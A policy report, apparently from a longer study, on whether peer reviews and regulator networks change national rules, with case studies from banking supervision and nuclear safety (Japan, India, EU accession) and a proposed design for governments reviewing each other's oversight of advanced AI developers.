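Regulators that took a larger part in the work of the Committee of European Securities Regulators, an EU network set up in 2001, adopted a standard sooner. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) found this in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption of standards*, a study of the network's members in 29 countries. They measured how central each regulator was by counting the years it had served alongside others on the network's board and in its permanent and working groups.

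The main analysis concerned a standard on how countries enforce accounting rules. The network's own review panel, in which members assess each other, scored each provision 0 if not adopted, 0.5 if partly adopted and 1 if adopted. By 2006, regulators more central to the network had adopted more of the standard. Adding centrality to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 12 to 24 percent.

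Most of the others caught up by 2010. Maggetti and Gilardi estimate that a country with a score of 0 in 2006 would have reached about 0.70 four years later, while one that started at 0.50 would have reached about 0.88, narrowing the gap between them from 0.50 to 0.18. Part of this narrowing is automatic, because a country that has already adopted nearly everything has little left to adopt.

The evidence is less clear on whether being central caused the earlier adoption. Maggetti and Gilardi found that regulators were more central in countries with large financial industries, especially newer EU members. These countries had more at stake in financial rules and might have adopted the standard early anyway. The analysis of adoption accounts for the number of domestic bodies involved in enforcement, but not the size of the financial industry.

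How close a country's rules were to the network's standards at the start doesn't explain adoption well. The countries that adopted all the standards included Britain and Ireland, whose rules were already close to them, but also Greece and Cyprus, whose rules were among the furthest away. In a survey by the network, 75 percent of regulators rated its influence on national regulation as quite high or very high, although they were rating a network they belonged to.

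### When the Basel Committee began grading its members

Until 2012, the Basel Committee left members to apply its standards as they saw fit. It then began formal peer reviews, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in banks' reported capital. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, note that the committee had never reviewed its members this way. Byres is a former secretary general of the committee.

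The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the procedure. After the usual self-assessment, experts from other members compare the country's banking rules with the Basel standard line by line. A second expert checks each apparent gap to exclude differences that are only in wording. The team then estimates how much the remaining gaps affect banks' reported ratios, usually for banks holding at least 60 percent of the relevant assets. It proposes grades, a separate team reviews the report, and the full committee approves and publishes it.

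Countries can improve their grades before publication by changing their rules. The authorities see a draft with preliminary grades about three months before publication, and the assessors take account of any changes made by a cut-off date shortly after the authorities see the draft. A country that needs more time for an important amendment can ask for a delay, normally of up to three months.

A regulator may therefore get a good final grade because the review led it to fix its rules before the cut-off. If a regulator corrects an obscure clause a few weeks after foreign experts object to it, the review is probably the reason. Such timing is better evidence of a review's influence than a high implementation rate, though the regulator might have already planned the change and scheduled it before the cut-off.

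The reviews address part of Verdier's objection, because they let the committee notice when a member loosens a rule. But they cover only written rules. Under the handbook, assessors are not expected to check whether banks follow the rules, and the quality of supervision is left to assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In the terms used for bribery laws, the committee grades implementation but not compliance. A regulator could therefore still favour its banks by keeping the correct rule and enforcing it leniently.

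The consequences of a low grade are also mild. In December 2025, the committee graded Britain's rules on stable funding and on large exposures to a single borrower "largely compliant", one notch below the top, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Two months earlier it had renamed the second-lowest grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". It said this was for clarity, but the new name also sounds less serious. Members report their own progress after a review, and the latest such reports in the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* date from March 2017.

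Das and Byres consider the programme a success and say that other financial standard-setters have copied it. They also report that, as memories of the crisis faded, some countries resisted because of national interests or objections from banks. Peer review therefore did not remove the domestic pressure Verdier described.

### What networks add to formal reviews

Regulators in a network can ask a colleague abroad for advice at any time, while a country may wait years for its next formal review. They also learn common methods by working together. The Basel Committee keeps a list of experts from its members who can serve as assessors, and these experts can take home what they learn about other countries' rules. Such contact may matter most in fields with few specialists, such as nuclear safety, where European regulators have their own network, or AI, where governments have connected their national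 institutes.

Regulators may also care what these colleagues think of them. A career bank supervisor will meet the same people for decades, and so has more reason to protect a reputation among them than a diplomat who will soon change posts. This could make peer pressure stronger, but the adoption studies measure links between agencies, so they don't show how much individual careers matter.

Networks help less when a reform needs support from outside the agency. Few voters have heard of the stable funding rules on which the Basel Committee graded Britain, so an opposition party can't put much pressure on the government with a disappointing grade. When IOSCO asked members in 2008 what stopped them from signing its agreement, some said they had trouble obtaining the necessary legal powers. Only a legislature could grant those powers, although foreign colleagues could explain which ones were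 needed.

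## Which of these mechanisms does the nuclear safety record support?

Nuclear regulators undergo formal peer reviews and also belong to networks, so several mechanisms can be tested within one field. The nuclear safety record supports conditionality and policy learning, but it supports domestic empowerment only weakly and hardly tests shaming or market enforcement.

States use three main instruments for peer review of nuclear safety. The first is a review of a national regulator by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, at the government's invitation. The review team consists mostly of senior regulators from other countries, who compare the host's laws and practice with the agency's safety standards. The second is an IAEA review of how an operator runs an individual plant. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission*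 (2015), for example, covers Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The third is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties report on their own safety arrangements every three years and question each other at a review meeting. The convention had 98 parties at the latest meeting, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026).

### Japan got the same advice twice

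In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which then regulated Japan's nuclear plants. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's licensing work and wrote many of the safety guides. The team's first recommendation, in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), was to clarify the two bodies' roles.

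The team also wanted inspectors to have access to a plant at any time. The law allowed inspections only in set periods, and some access outside those periods depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

Japan acted on neither recommendation before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, and it hosted no follow-up review. In 2012 it replaced both bodies with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), outside the economy ministry. This settled the confusion over roles, but the accident explains the change far better than a recommendation made five years earlier.

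The 2007 review may even have given false comfort. The team judged NISA "effectively independent" of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. In 2012 a parliamentary investigation blamed the accident partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

In December 2013 the new authority, the NRA, asked to be reviewed, and 19 regulators from 17 countries arrived in January 2016. They praised Japan's new safety requirements but found its approach to inspections "essentially the same 9 years later" (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan*, 2016). The NRA could not carry out one type of inspection until the operator applied for it. In one control room, the team watched inspectors tick off indicators on a checklist while ignoring numerous alarms.

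This time Japan changed the law. Days after receiving the final report in April 2016, the NRA announced it would revise the legislation, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan Aims to Beef up Nuke Safety Check Competency After Bad Review* (2016). On April 7, 2017, parliament passed the revision, which gave inspectors free access to all facilities at any time.

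| | 2007 review | 2016 review |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NISA, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | NRA, separate from that ministry |
| Advice on inspections | Authority to inspect at any time | Free access at any time and a simpler, more flexible system |
| Regulator's own plans | Informal visits between the permitted inspections | A new inspection law |
| What followed | No change in the law before the accident | A new law within 15 months |

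Outsiders gave Japan nearly the same advice twice, and it led to reform only when the regulator wanted to use it and had the standing to do so, as domestic empowerment predicts. A Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 team said that Japan had never acted on the earlier criticism of inspections (Claims Journal, 2016).

But the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had recognized the problem and intended to change the law before the reviewers arrived. It says it also started work on the weaknesses it had identified itself without waiting for the final report. The reviewers noted that nobody had begun drafting a bill, so the review could have sped up the law. The review could also have helped before the reviewers arrived, because the NRA identified those weaknesses in a self-assessment it wrote for the mission.

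Japan's case gives only weak support to domestic empowerment. To show that the review empowered the NRA, we would need evidence that a ministry, the power companies or members of parliament resisted the change and gave way because of the report. We don't have that evidence, and after Fukushima a bill to strengthen inspections may have faced little serious opposition anyway.

When reviewers returned in January 2020, they closed 10 of the 13 recommendations from 2016, including the one on inspections. The new inspection system was still being trialled and would not fully start until April. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020), the team said it was relying on "progress made and confidence in effective completion". Reviewers can therefore close a recommendation because a country has adopted a new system, before anyone knows how well inspectors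 use it.

Some of the change was already visible in practice, though. In 2016, resident inspectors had received only eight days of formal training after a period of supervised work. By 2020, new inspectors had to complete a two-year programme, and unannounced inspections had begun.

The IAEA reviewed Japan again in early 2026 and sent its report that May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna said the IAEA had observed a highly independent regulator, but this is the government's own summary, and the 2007 team had also thought well of NISA's independence.

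### India's ten-year wait

A review can also take effect long after anyone would think to measure it. India's government created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by executive order rather than by a dedicated law. The board also depended for much of its staff on the Department of Atomic Energy, which promotes nuclear power.

An IAEA team reviewed India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) in March 2015. It advised the government to "embed the AERB's regulatory independence in law" and to separate the board from bodies that could unduly influence it, as Mohan reported for an Indian think tank.

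The government cited the more flattering part of the review when members of parliament asked about an independent safety authority. A minister replied that the IAEA had acknowledged the board's "functional independence", according to Shashi Tharoor's *Independent Nuclear Safety Authority*. In another answer, in the Parliament of India's records, the government disclosed that the team had also recommended putting this independence into law. It did not pass such a law for another decade.

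India's follow-up was also slow, taking place in June 2022, more than seven years after the review. IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up within two to four years, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association.

In December 2025, India passed the SHANTI Act, which replaced its main nuclear laws and gave the board a statutory basis. This meets part of the recommendation. Abolishing the board would now require Parliament to change the law, but a statutory regulator can still depend on the people it regulates. Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition* argues that the board must now demonstrate its independence in practice. PWOnlyIAS's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act*, a guide for exam candidates, says the Department of Atomic Energy will form the committee that selects the board's members. If that is right,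 the act falls well short of the separation the reviewers wanted.

The main reason for the act was financial. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047 and is opening the industry to private companies. The government's key points in PIB's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)* (2025) include private participation, the board's new status and the 2047 target, but not the IAEA's advice. According to Indian Infrastructure's *A New Approach*, statutory status should give developers, lenders and insurers more confidence in the regulator.

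The idea of a statutory nuclear regulator predates the review. India's government introduced a bill to create one in 2011, after Fukushima, but the bill lapsed in 2014. The review probably helped keep the proposal under consideration until the government had its own reason to adopt it, much as the African Peer Review Mechanism's proposals were available when Kenya needed a new constitution. But nobody has shown that the act's drafters relied on the review, so the evidence for a delayed effect is weak.

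Market enforcement is untested in nuclear safety. Lenders played a role, but there is no sign that investors reacted to the 2015 report. They wanted a predictable regulator for their own reasons, and would probably have wanted one without a review.

### Eight reactors and the price of joining the EU

The best evidence for conditionality is the closure of eight Soviet-designed reactors in Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. At its 1992 Munich summit, the G7 called for the quick closure of reactors of these types and offered help with safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear and EU accession*, but all eight were still running in 2000.

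By then the three countries wanted to join the EU, which insisted that candidates upgrade or close their unsafe reactors. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) had assessed the candidates' plants around 2000. Its findings differed a good deal between plants, but every reactor in the table closed.

| Reactors | What Western regulators reported | Closed at the end of | Joined the EU |
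|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | Design flaws that nobody could realistically fix | 2004 and 2009 | May 2004 |
| Bohunice V1, two units, Slovakia | Major upgrade nearly complete | 2006 and 2008 | May 2004 |
| Kozloduy 1 to 4, Bulgaria | Improved, but below an acceptable level of safety | 2002 (units 1 and 2) and 2006 (units 3 and 4) | January 2007 |

The EU also ran its own peer review. At the end of May 2001, experts from the member states presented a report on nuclear safety in the candidate countries. In June, the member states' ambassadors told the EU's negotiators to take its recommendations into account, according to Times Higher Education's *Presidency note on monitoring nuclear safety in candidate countries* (2002). A month later they approved a procedure for checking whether candidates were keeping their commitments, according to the Council of the European Union's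 *Peer review status report* (2002). Candidates did not examine the members' reactors in return.

By the time of the 2001 review, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria had agreed to close some of the reactors, and the G7 had wanted all of them shut for almost a decade. The review helped the EU monitor a bargain that governments had largely settled elsewhere.

The technical findings mattered little to the bargain over Bohunice and Kozloduy. WENRA described a major upgrade programme at Bohunice V1 as nearing completion, but Slovakia still had to close both units. Bulgaria also spent heavily on Kozloduy 3 and 4. IAEA experts reported favourably on the two units in 2002, as did EU experts after a visit in 2003, but Bulgaria closed them on the last day of 2006, the day before it joined the EU. The favourable reviews gave Bulgarian politicians grounds to complain about the closure.

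These reactors would almost certainly have run for longer otherwise. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government announced that it would restart the Bohunice unit it had closed days earlier. The European Commission objected that this would break the accession treaty, the gas returned, and the unit stayed shut.

Conditionality usually weakens once a state has received its reward, as the EU's monitoring of corruption in Bulgaria after 2007 showed. But Lithuania and Slovakia still closed their reactors after joining the EU, probably because their accession treaties set binding dates. It also helped that anyone can check whether a reactor is running, whereas a government can dispute for years whether its courts are independent.

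The reactor closures support conditionality, because the countries resisted for years and then complied when EU membership depended on it. But the closures don't show that a review makes conditionality work better, because the EU did not change its demands even when findings about a reactor were favourable.

### Which methods regulators copied

Japan's inspection reform is better evidence for policy learning than for domestic empowerment. After the 2016 review, the NRA set up a study team, which decided to build on the American system for overseeing reactors. That system combines inspectors' findings with measures of each plant's performance and prioritizes the problems that matter most for safety. The NRA sent staff to the United States to learn the system, and they helped introduce it when they returned.

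The NRA copied a peer's method, which points to policy learning. In 2007, by contrast, reviewers found that Japanese regulators had difficulty seeing the relevance of a foreign incident until something similar happened in Japan. The NRA may not have needed a formal review to find the American system, which any nuclear regulator would know. But the reviewers, who included an American regulator, told it to use a less prescriptive approach based on risk.

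European regulators have learned from each other in a more organized way. After assessing the candidate countries, WENRA's members began comparing their own rules. They wrote common safety requirements, called reference levels, and committed to bringing their national rules up to them by 2010.

Suppose a reference level requires a full safety review of every plant every ten years. Under WENRA's system, a country gets an A if its rules already require this, a B if they differ in a way it can justify on safety grounds, and a C if the difference is a gap it should close. Every C goes into a national action plan (WENRA 2011), so a general exchange of experience produces a list of specific rules to change.

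The regulators who agree to the levels often write or propose the rules at home, so they can act on what they learn more easily than a diplomat can. But they also choose the levels together. When WENRA presented its first results, it said that existing plants already met 88 percent of the required levels, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Safety at nuclear plants*. That left only 12 percent of the levels on which the network could change practice. If plants later met 95 percent, only 7 percentage points of that score could be new.

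WENRA also keeps changing the levels. It revised them in 2014, with 2017 as the target for putting them into national rules, and revised them again in 2020. In 2026 it was still tracking implementation of the 2020 levels (*Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels*). A country's score can fall because the standard has risen, even if its rules have improved.

Writing the 2014 reference levels into national rules is only part of the task, and WENRA (2023) also compared how far operators had applied them at their plants. The Basel Committee's reviews do not include a comparison of this kind.

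The 2014 revision drew on the EU's stress tests. After Fukushima, operators worked out how their plants would cope with extreme earthquakes and floods, or with a loss of power and cooling. National regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. WENRA used the findings when it added a passage on natural hazards to its reference levels, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*.

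The effect of the stress tests is hard to separate from the effect of the accident. Every nuclear regulator had seen a tsunami disable a plant's cooling systems, and most would have looked for similar weaknesses at home even without the tests. The American regulator, which took no part in the EU's tests, ordered its operators in 2012 to prepare for a prolonged loss of power. The European reviews probably had more influence on the details, because a foreign team could notice a weakness that a regulator had missed and pass on a solution from another plant.

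The record supports policy learning, since regulators have adopted particular methods and requirements from other regulators. It doesn't show how much of that learning depended on formal review. It also provides little evidence about socialization, because nobody has measured what these regulators wanted before they joined the network.

### What is left for shaming to work with

Nuclear peer reviews give a government's critics rather little to use against it. The IAEA described its reviews in 2007 as "neither an inspection nor an audit", and its reports on regulators begin with a warning against comparing the number of recommendations between countries. The warning is sensible, because a wider review will find more problems, but it also prevents the kind of ranking that embarrasses governments.

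Publication is often optional. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each state decides whether to release its own report. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which power companies review each other's plants, keeps its findings confidential. WENRA's regulators produced a one-page progress summary each year from 2011, but at first only members could see it, according to WENRA's *RHWG quantitative reporting on regulatory harmonisation as of 1 January 2018* (2018).

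The Convention's parties must also agree on the summary of their meeting. In April 2026 they approved it by consensus at the end of the second week, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A state can therefore object to criticism of itself, which members of the OECD's bribery group can't do. Governments can publish the praise they receive. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, announced that all participating parties agreed that Lithuania was properly meeting its obligations.

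The British government made the sharpest public criticism at that meeting in its own statement, accusing Russia of preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job by occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The war prompted this criticism, and Russia can dismiss it as coming from an adversary.

Shaming is still possible when a government allows publicity. In January 2016, the leader of the IAEA team criticized Japan's inspection system at a press conference in Tokyo, and the head of the NRA publicly acknowledged the shortcomings. News coverage may have made it harder for Japan to ignore the problem again, but the NRA already planned to deal with it. The 2007 report is also public, and its criticism of the inspection law produced no change in nine years.

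Shaming is therefore untested. To test it, researchers could compare how quickly governments act on similar recommendations in published and unpublished reports. They would have to control for governments being more likely to agree to publication when they expect a good review. The IAEA would also have to let researchers see the unpublished reports.

### Too few accidents to count

None of these cases shows directly that reviews have prevented accidents, because serious accidents are too rare. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and peer reviews halve that risk. WENRA's members had 136 reactors when it revised its levels in 2014. Over a decade, those reactors would run for 1,360 reactor-years, so we would expect 0.136 serious accidents without the reviews and 0.068 with them.

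The chance of no accident in that decade would be about 87 percent without the reviews and 93 percent with them, so a decade without an accident is almost as likely whether or not the reviews work. Even without the reviews, the same reactors would take about 735 years to have ten accidents.

Researchers have to study laws, inspections and equipment instead, and assume that these make accidents less likely. That assumption is reasonable when an inspector notices an alarm, but less secure when a law changes a regulator's legal status. The eight closures are the exception, because a closed reactor can't have the kind of accident that a running one can, although its spent fuel still needs care.

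Accidents also make it harder to judge the effect of the reviews that follow them. Fukushima led to Japan's new regulator, the EU's stress tests and the revised reference levels within about three years. The accident is the main alternative to peer review as an explanation for most of the reforms described here.

Selection effects also limit the conclusion. The IAEA reviews regulators only when their governments invite it. The NRA wanted to restore public trust and had already planned changes, so its good record afterwards is weak evidence of what a review would achieve with a reluctant host. But a government that invites a review may still be unwilling to change. Japan also invited the 2007 team, then left the inspection law as it was.

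This objection applies less to the EU candidates, which had volunteered to join the EU but had not wanted to close their reactors. The grade for conditionality is therefore the most secure here, even though it rests on only three countries. The grades for policy learning and domestic empowerment depend much more on regulators who had already decided to improve.

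## Which design features matter, and what would they mean for a peer review of AI?

A government decides whether to invite a review of its nuclear regulator, and whether to publish its report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Other peer reviews give the reviewed government much less control. Governments that wanted to review each other's oversight of AI would have to choose among these arrangements, and the evidence is better for some choices than for others.

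Most of the evidence on design features comes from surveys and interviews with participants, who can say whether a meeting put them under pressure but can't easily isolate the effect of one rule. The OECD bribery group, for example, publishes its reports, stops governments from blocking them and checks on progress afterwards, so its success is not clear evidence for any one of these rules.

### Who reviews, and who chooses the reviewers?

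Specialists seem to make better reviewers than diplomats. Interviewees in Jongen's 2018 comparison of three corruption reviews said diplomats at the UN meetings often knew too little about corruption to ask critical questions and turned the discussion to procedure. Diplomats also seldom take what they learn back to the ministries that make policy. But specialists need some diplomatic skill too, and Carraro and Jongen's 2020 paper notes that FATF and the UN corruption review both train their reviewers.

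Jongen found no sign that officials trust each other more in a small group of similar countries. Trust averaged 2.84 out of 4 in the OECD group, which then had 43 members, and 2.93 in the UN review, which had 183. The UN review's size did cause disagreement about its purpose. Several Western European delegates wanted it to pressure governments, while several from other regions wanted it only to help them learn. This disagreement led to the compromise that gave the review its weak rules.

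The OECD's aid reviews suggest how to stop governments from picking friendly examiners. The secretariat proposes two examiners based on factors such as language, experience and whether they are busy with another review, and it avoids obvious conflicts of interest and repeated pairings. Iannantuoni and colleagues credit these rules for the lack of favouritism in the choice of examiners. Donors had more influence over which country the examiners visited, and control over this evidence may matter as much as control over the choice of examiners.

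### Can a government block or hide its report?

In the UN corruption review, the reviewed government has to agree to the text. Other delegates suspect governments of softening their own reports, and Jongen found that this suspicion damages the review's standing whether or not it is justified. The bribery group avoids this problem with a rule of consensus minus one, which means the reviewed country can't block the text, but the rule encourages delegates to protect each other. Discussion among members partly counters that protection, because a delegate whose country has already received a tough recommendation may insist that others receive it too.

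Publication has a clearer drawback. Carraro and Jongen (2018), in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed*, compared the UN's human rights review, which webcasts its meetings and publishes its documents, with the more confidential UN corruption review. They used an online survey and 43 interviews with people involved in the two reviews. Participants thought transparency increased the pressure on states but harmed mutual learning. It also did not seem to ensure that all states were treated equally.

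Carraro and Jongen chose two young UN reviews of politically sensitive subjects to keep other differences small, but some remained. Diplomats deliver most of the recommendations in the human rights review, while specialists carry out the corruption reviews, and this alone could explain some of the gap in learning. The study also measured participants' beliefs and did not test whether governments learned or changed anything.

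The bribery group suggests a way to reduce the trade-off. Its members argue in private and then publish the report, yet participants rated learning there about as highly as in the UN corruption review, which publishes far less. Officials may be able to speak frankly in a private meeting even if they know a critical report will follow, so an audience in the room probably harms learning more than a published report does.

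If publication is optional, the governments with the worst reports have the most reason to keep them private. About 62 percent of states publish their full reports under the UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC), according to U4's *Future-proofing UNCAC reviews through transparency and civil society* (2025). Readers can't assume that the other 38 percent performed equally well.

### What can reviewers see for themselves?

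A review without a visit relies heavily on what the government says about itself. A UN official told Jongen that for information, "we are at the mercy of the state party under review". Visits are optional in the UN corruption review, but almost every state now accepts one.

A visit helps less if the government controls whom the reviewers meet. U4 reports that officials often sit in on reviewers' meetings with civic groups, and that these groups can't send reviewers confidential written reports. UN figures show that 95 percent of visits involve somebody from outside government, but that person may be a company representative or an academic. Only 42 percent of the civic groups U4 surveyed thought the self-assessment stage had been inclusive in their country. One of the U4 report's two writers works for the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civic groups that campaigns for more access, but the rules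 support the complaint.

Other reviews check a government's account in ways that take little effort. In the Organization of American States' corruption review, civic groups can answer the same questionnaire as the government, and the organization publishes their answers. The Global Forum, which reviews how about 160 jurisdictions cooperate on tax, asks other governments how the reviewed state has handled their requests for help. Their answers are harder for that state to influence than those of its own officials, whom it can prepare before a visit.

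Visits also take time. Some of the OECD's other tax reviews happen every year, partly because nobody has to travel. Making a review both frequent and thorough is expensive.

### What happens after the report?

Deadlines for reporting back vary widely. UNCAC Coalition's *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2022) compares six anti-corruption mechanisms and lists deadlines of 18 months for the Council of Europe's review, 24 months for the bribery group and three years for countries under FATF's regular follow-up. The American states' review is much slower. Its sixth round, which began in 2020, checks recommendations from the third, which began in 2008. In the UN review, where follow-up is voluntary, only 39 countries had published follow-up plans from the first cycle by October 2022, and two from the second.

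Delegates told Jongen that even the prospect of more frequent reporting can prompt a government to act. But reporting takes time that officials could spend carrying out the recommendations. A deadline is most useful when the recommendation is specific. If reviewers ask a government to "consider" a law, nobody can tell whether the government has considered it enough.

The parties to the UN Convention against Corruption agreed on new review rules in December 2025. According to UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*, the new reviews will begin in 2027 and will examine progress on earlier findings. But governments can still choose whether to publish full reports, involve civic groups and report on progress afterwards. Fifteen years of criticism have not changed this, because rule changes need consensus and governments that benefit from weak rules can block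 stronger ones. The founders of an AI review should therefore not count on being able to tighten its rules later.

Consequences can increase in steps. The Coalition counts 12 measures that the bribery group can take against a member that falls short. The Open Government Partnership, a voluntary group of governments and civic organizations, can expel a country after three years of negative reports. Expulsion protects the partnership's reputation, but it also stops the review of a government that probably needs review.

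### What exists for AI in late 2026

Governments have set up bodies to compare testing methods, collect companies' reports and summarize research on AI, but none of the main ones reviews how a government oversees its AI developers.

The closest thing to a peer review of AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In 2026 they completed their first guide to good practice, which explains how to choose benchmarks, compare results and find out the most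 a model can do (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). This transnational network helps its members learn, but it is not a peer review because they don't assess each other.

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, these organizations describe their own practices and the OECD publishes their reports. A simpler version, launched in June 2026, should make it easier for small companies to take part (OECD (2026)). The OECD does not endorse or certify the companies it lists, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains. The framework resembles the self-assessment that begins a peer review, except that companies write it instead of governments.

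In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose experts summarize research, and a global dialogue on AI governance, where governments and others exchange views. Neither the panel nor the dialogue examines individual states.

The proposal nearest to a peer review comes from SCSP, an American think tank. Members would review each other's domestic AI regulators, as FATF's members do for financial crime, and those that broke the common rules would face consequences in the market. AI companies would vote on the rules alongside states, with half the states' total voting weight, so they would help write the rules their own regulators are reviewed against.

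Other proposals involve external monitoring or audits of companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would certify states' regulation of the most advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing-power threshold, and of their developers' security and governance.

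### A review of how governments oversee AI developers

Suppose ten governments agree to review how each oversees the companies that build the most advanced AI models, much as the bribery group reviews how states police their exporters. The reviewers would check whether each government can get models tested and what it does with the results, but they would not test models themselves.

The standard could consist of four duties. For each, reviewers would look separately for implementation and compliance:

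| The government's duty | Implementation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Know what developers are building | A law gives the regulator access to models and safety records | Dates of the regulator's requests and the developers' answers |
| Have models checked for serious dangers | The regulator has trained staff, computing power and a budget | Results reached officials before release |
| Find out about serious incidents | Developers must report them within a fixed number of days | Incident files match what other governments and researchers knew |
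| Act when a developer breaks the rules | Published criteria for delaying a release or imposing a fine | Cases opened, and how they ended |

Governments could meet these duties in different ways. One might license each model, while another might require developers to publish safety plans and punish those that ignore them. Anti-corruption reviewers already accept different laws if they serve the same purpose.

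ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote that the federal government was regularly preventing the release of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, peer reviewers of the United States would find that the government was willing to act but would recommend that it publish its criteria. CFR asks in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* whether a proposed American testing body would have guaranteed access to models or depend on each company's discretion. If reviewers recommended guaranteed access, that could help the body make its case in Congress.

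The secretariat would choose three reviewers from a pool of specialists. At least one would come from a country without a leading AI developer, and none could have recent financial ties to an AI company. The reviewed government could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, but it could not choose the replacement.

The government would first assess itself. Other members would report whether it had warned them about dangerous incidents, and researchers, civic groups and developers' employees could write to the reviewers in confidence. The reviewers would then spend a week in the country and meet developers and their critics without officials present.

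They would also choose which of the regulator's files to read. Suppose the regulator handled 30 model releases in two years and skipped the required checks on six of them. If the government picks the files, the reviewers may see none of those six. If they pick five files at random, the chance of missing all six is:

24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28 × 21/27 × 20/26 ≈ 0.30

They would therefore have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. With ten files, the chance would be about 93 percent.

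The members would discuss the draft in private, adopt it without needing the reviewed government's consent and publish it within six months of the first questionnaire. The government would report on urgent recommendations six months later and on the rest after a year. The next full review would start two years after the first. If the government had ignored a major recommendation, the reviewers would return early and ask to meet the responsible minister.

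### Where AI would strain the design

Companies can release several new models in the time it takes to write one report. A review that certified particular models as safe would therefore fail, but a review of regulators would have less trouble, because their powers and habits change more slowly. The standard could require up-to-date checks without naming them, and leave the current methods to an annex that members revise every year, as European nuclear regulators revise their reference levels. A short written check each year would also show whether the regulator had kept up between visits.

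Secrecy is harder to deal with. Reviewers who read a regulator's files don't need a company's code, but the files may describe how a model could help someone build a weapon. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold such details. Reviewers could do the same by putting sensitive findings in a confidential annex.

Some governments would classify whole files. An official with security clearance could then answer a few fixed questions for the reviewers, such as whether the tests took place before release and who saw the results. These answers would be weaker evidence than the files, because the official works for the government under review. The published report should therefore include the number of files the reviewers requested but could not read, so that readers would know if a government had classified nearly everything.

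The review would need only a few people, but they would be very hard to find. Ten members on a two-year cycle would mean five reviews a year. If each review took three reviewers six weeks, the total would be 90 weeks of work a year, or about two people working full time. These reviewers would have to understand both regulation and the testing of advanced models, and the institutes that employ such people are short of them. France's institute has published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when they lack time, computing power, access and expertise. Pairing experienced reviewers with newer ones, as the OECD's aid reviews do, would gradually increase the number of qualified reviewers.

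A deeper problem is that very few countries have leading AI developers. Belfield argues that international governance can concentrate on five to ten companies, which would make the review manageable but less mutual. Nearly every member of the bribery group has exporters to police, so reviewers know what it is like to face the same questions. Most members of an AI group would be questioning the United States about its oversight of leading developers without ever having had to oversee any themselves.

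The United States would also have more power in such a group than in the bribery group, where some delegates already think it has too much. Other members' companies and ministries use American models, so their governments might hesitate to criticize the agency that oversees those models. Washington could also leave, having already left its seat empty at the UN human rights review. China has leading developers too, but does not belong to the network of AI institutes. A group without China would find it easier to share sensitive information, but would not cover some of the most important companies. It may be best to start with willing governments and write the standard so that China could later accept the parts that don't involve classified files.

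Strict oversight could also push risky work elsewhere. When the bribery group became more demanding, firms from countries outside it probably paid more bribes. AI developers might train or release models from a country that doesn't take part. Members could limit this by applying their rules to any advanced model that a company sells in their markets, wherever it was developed. But those rules would not cover models that anyone can download and run.

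### Should there be a list?

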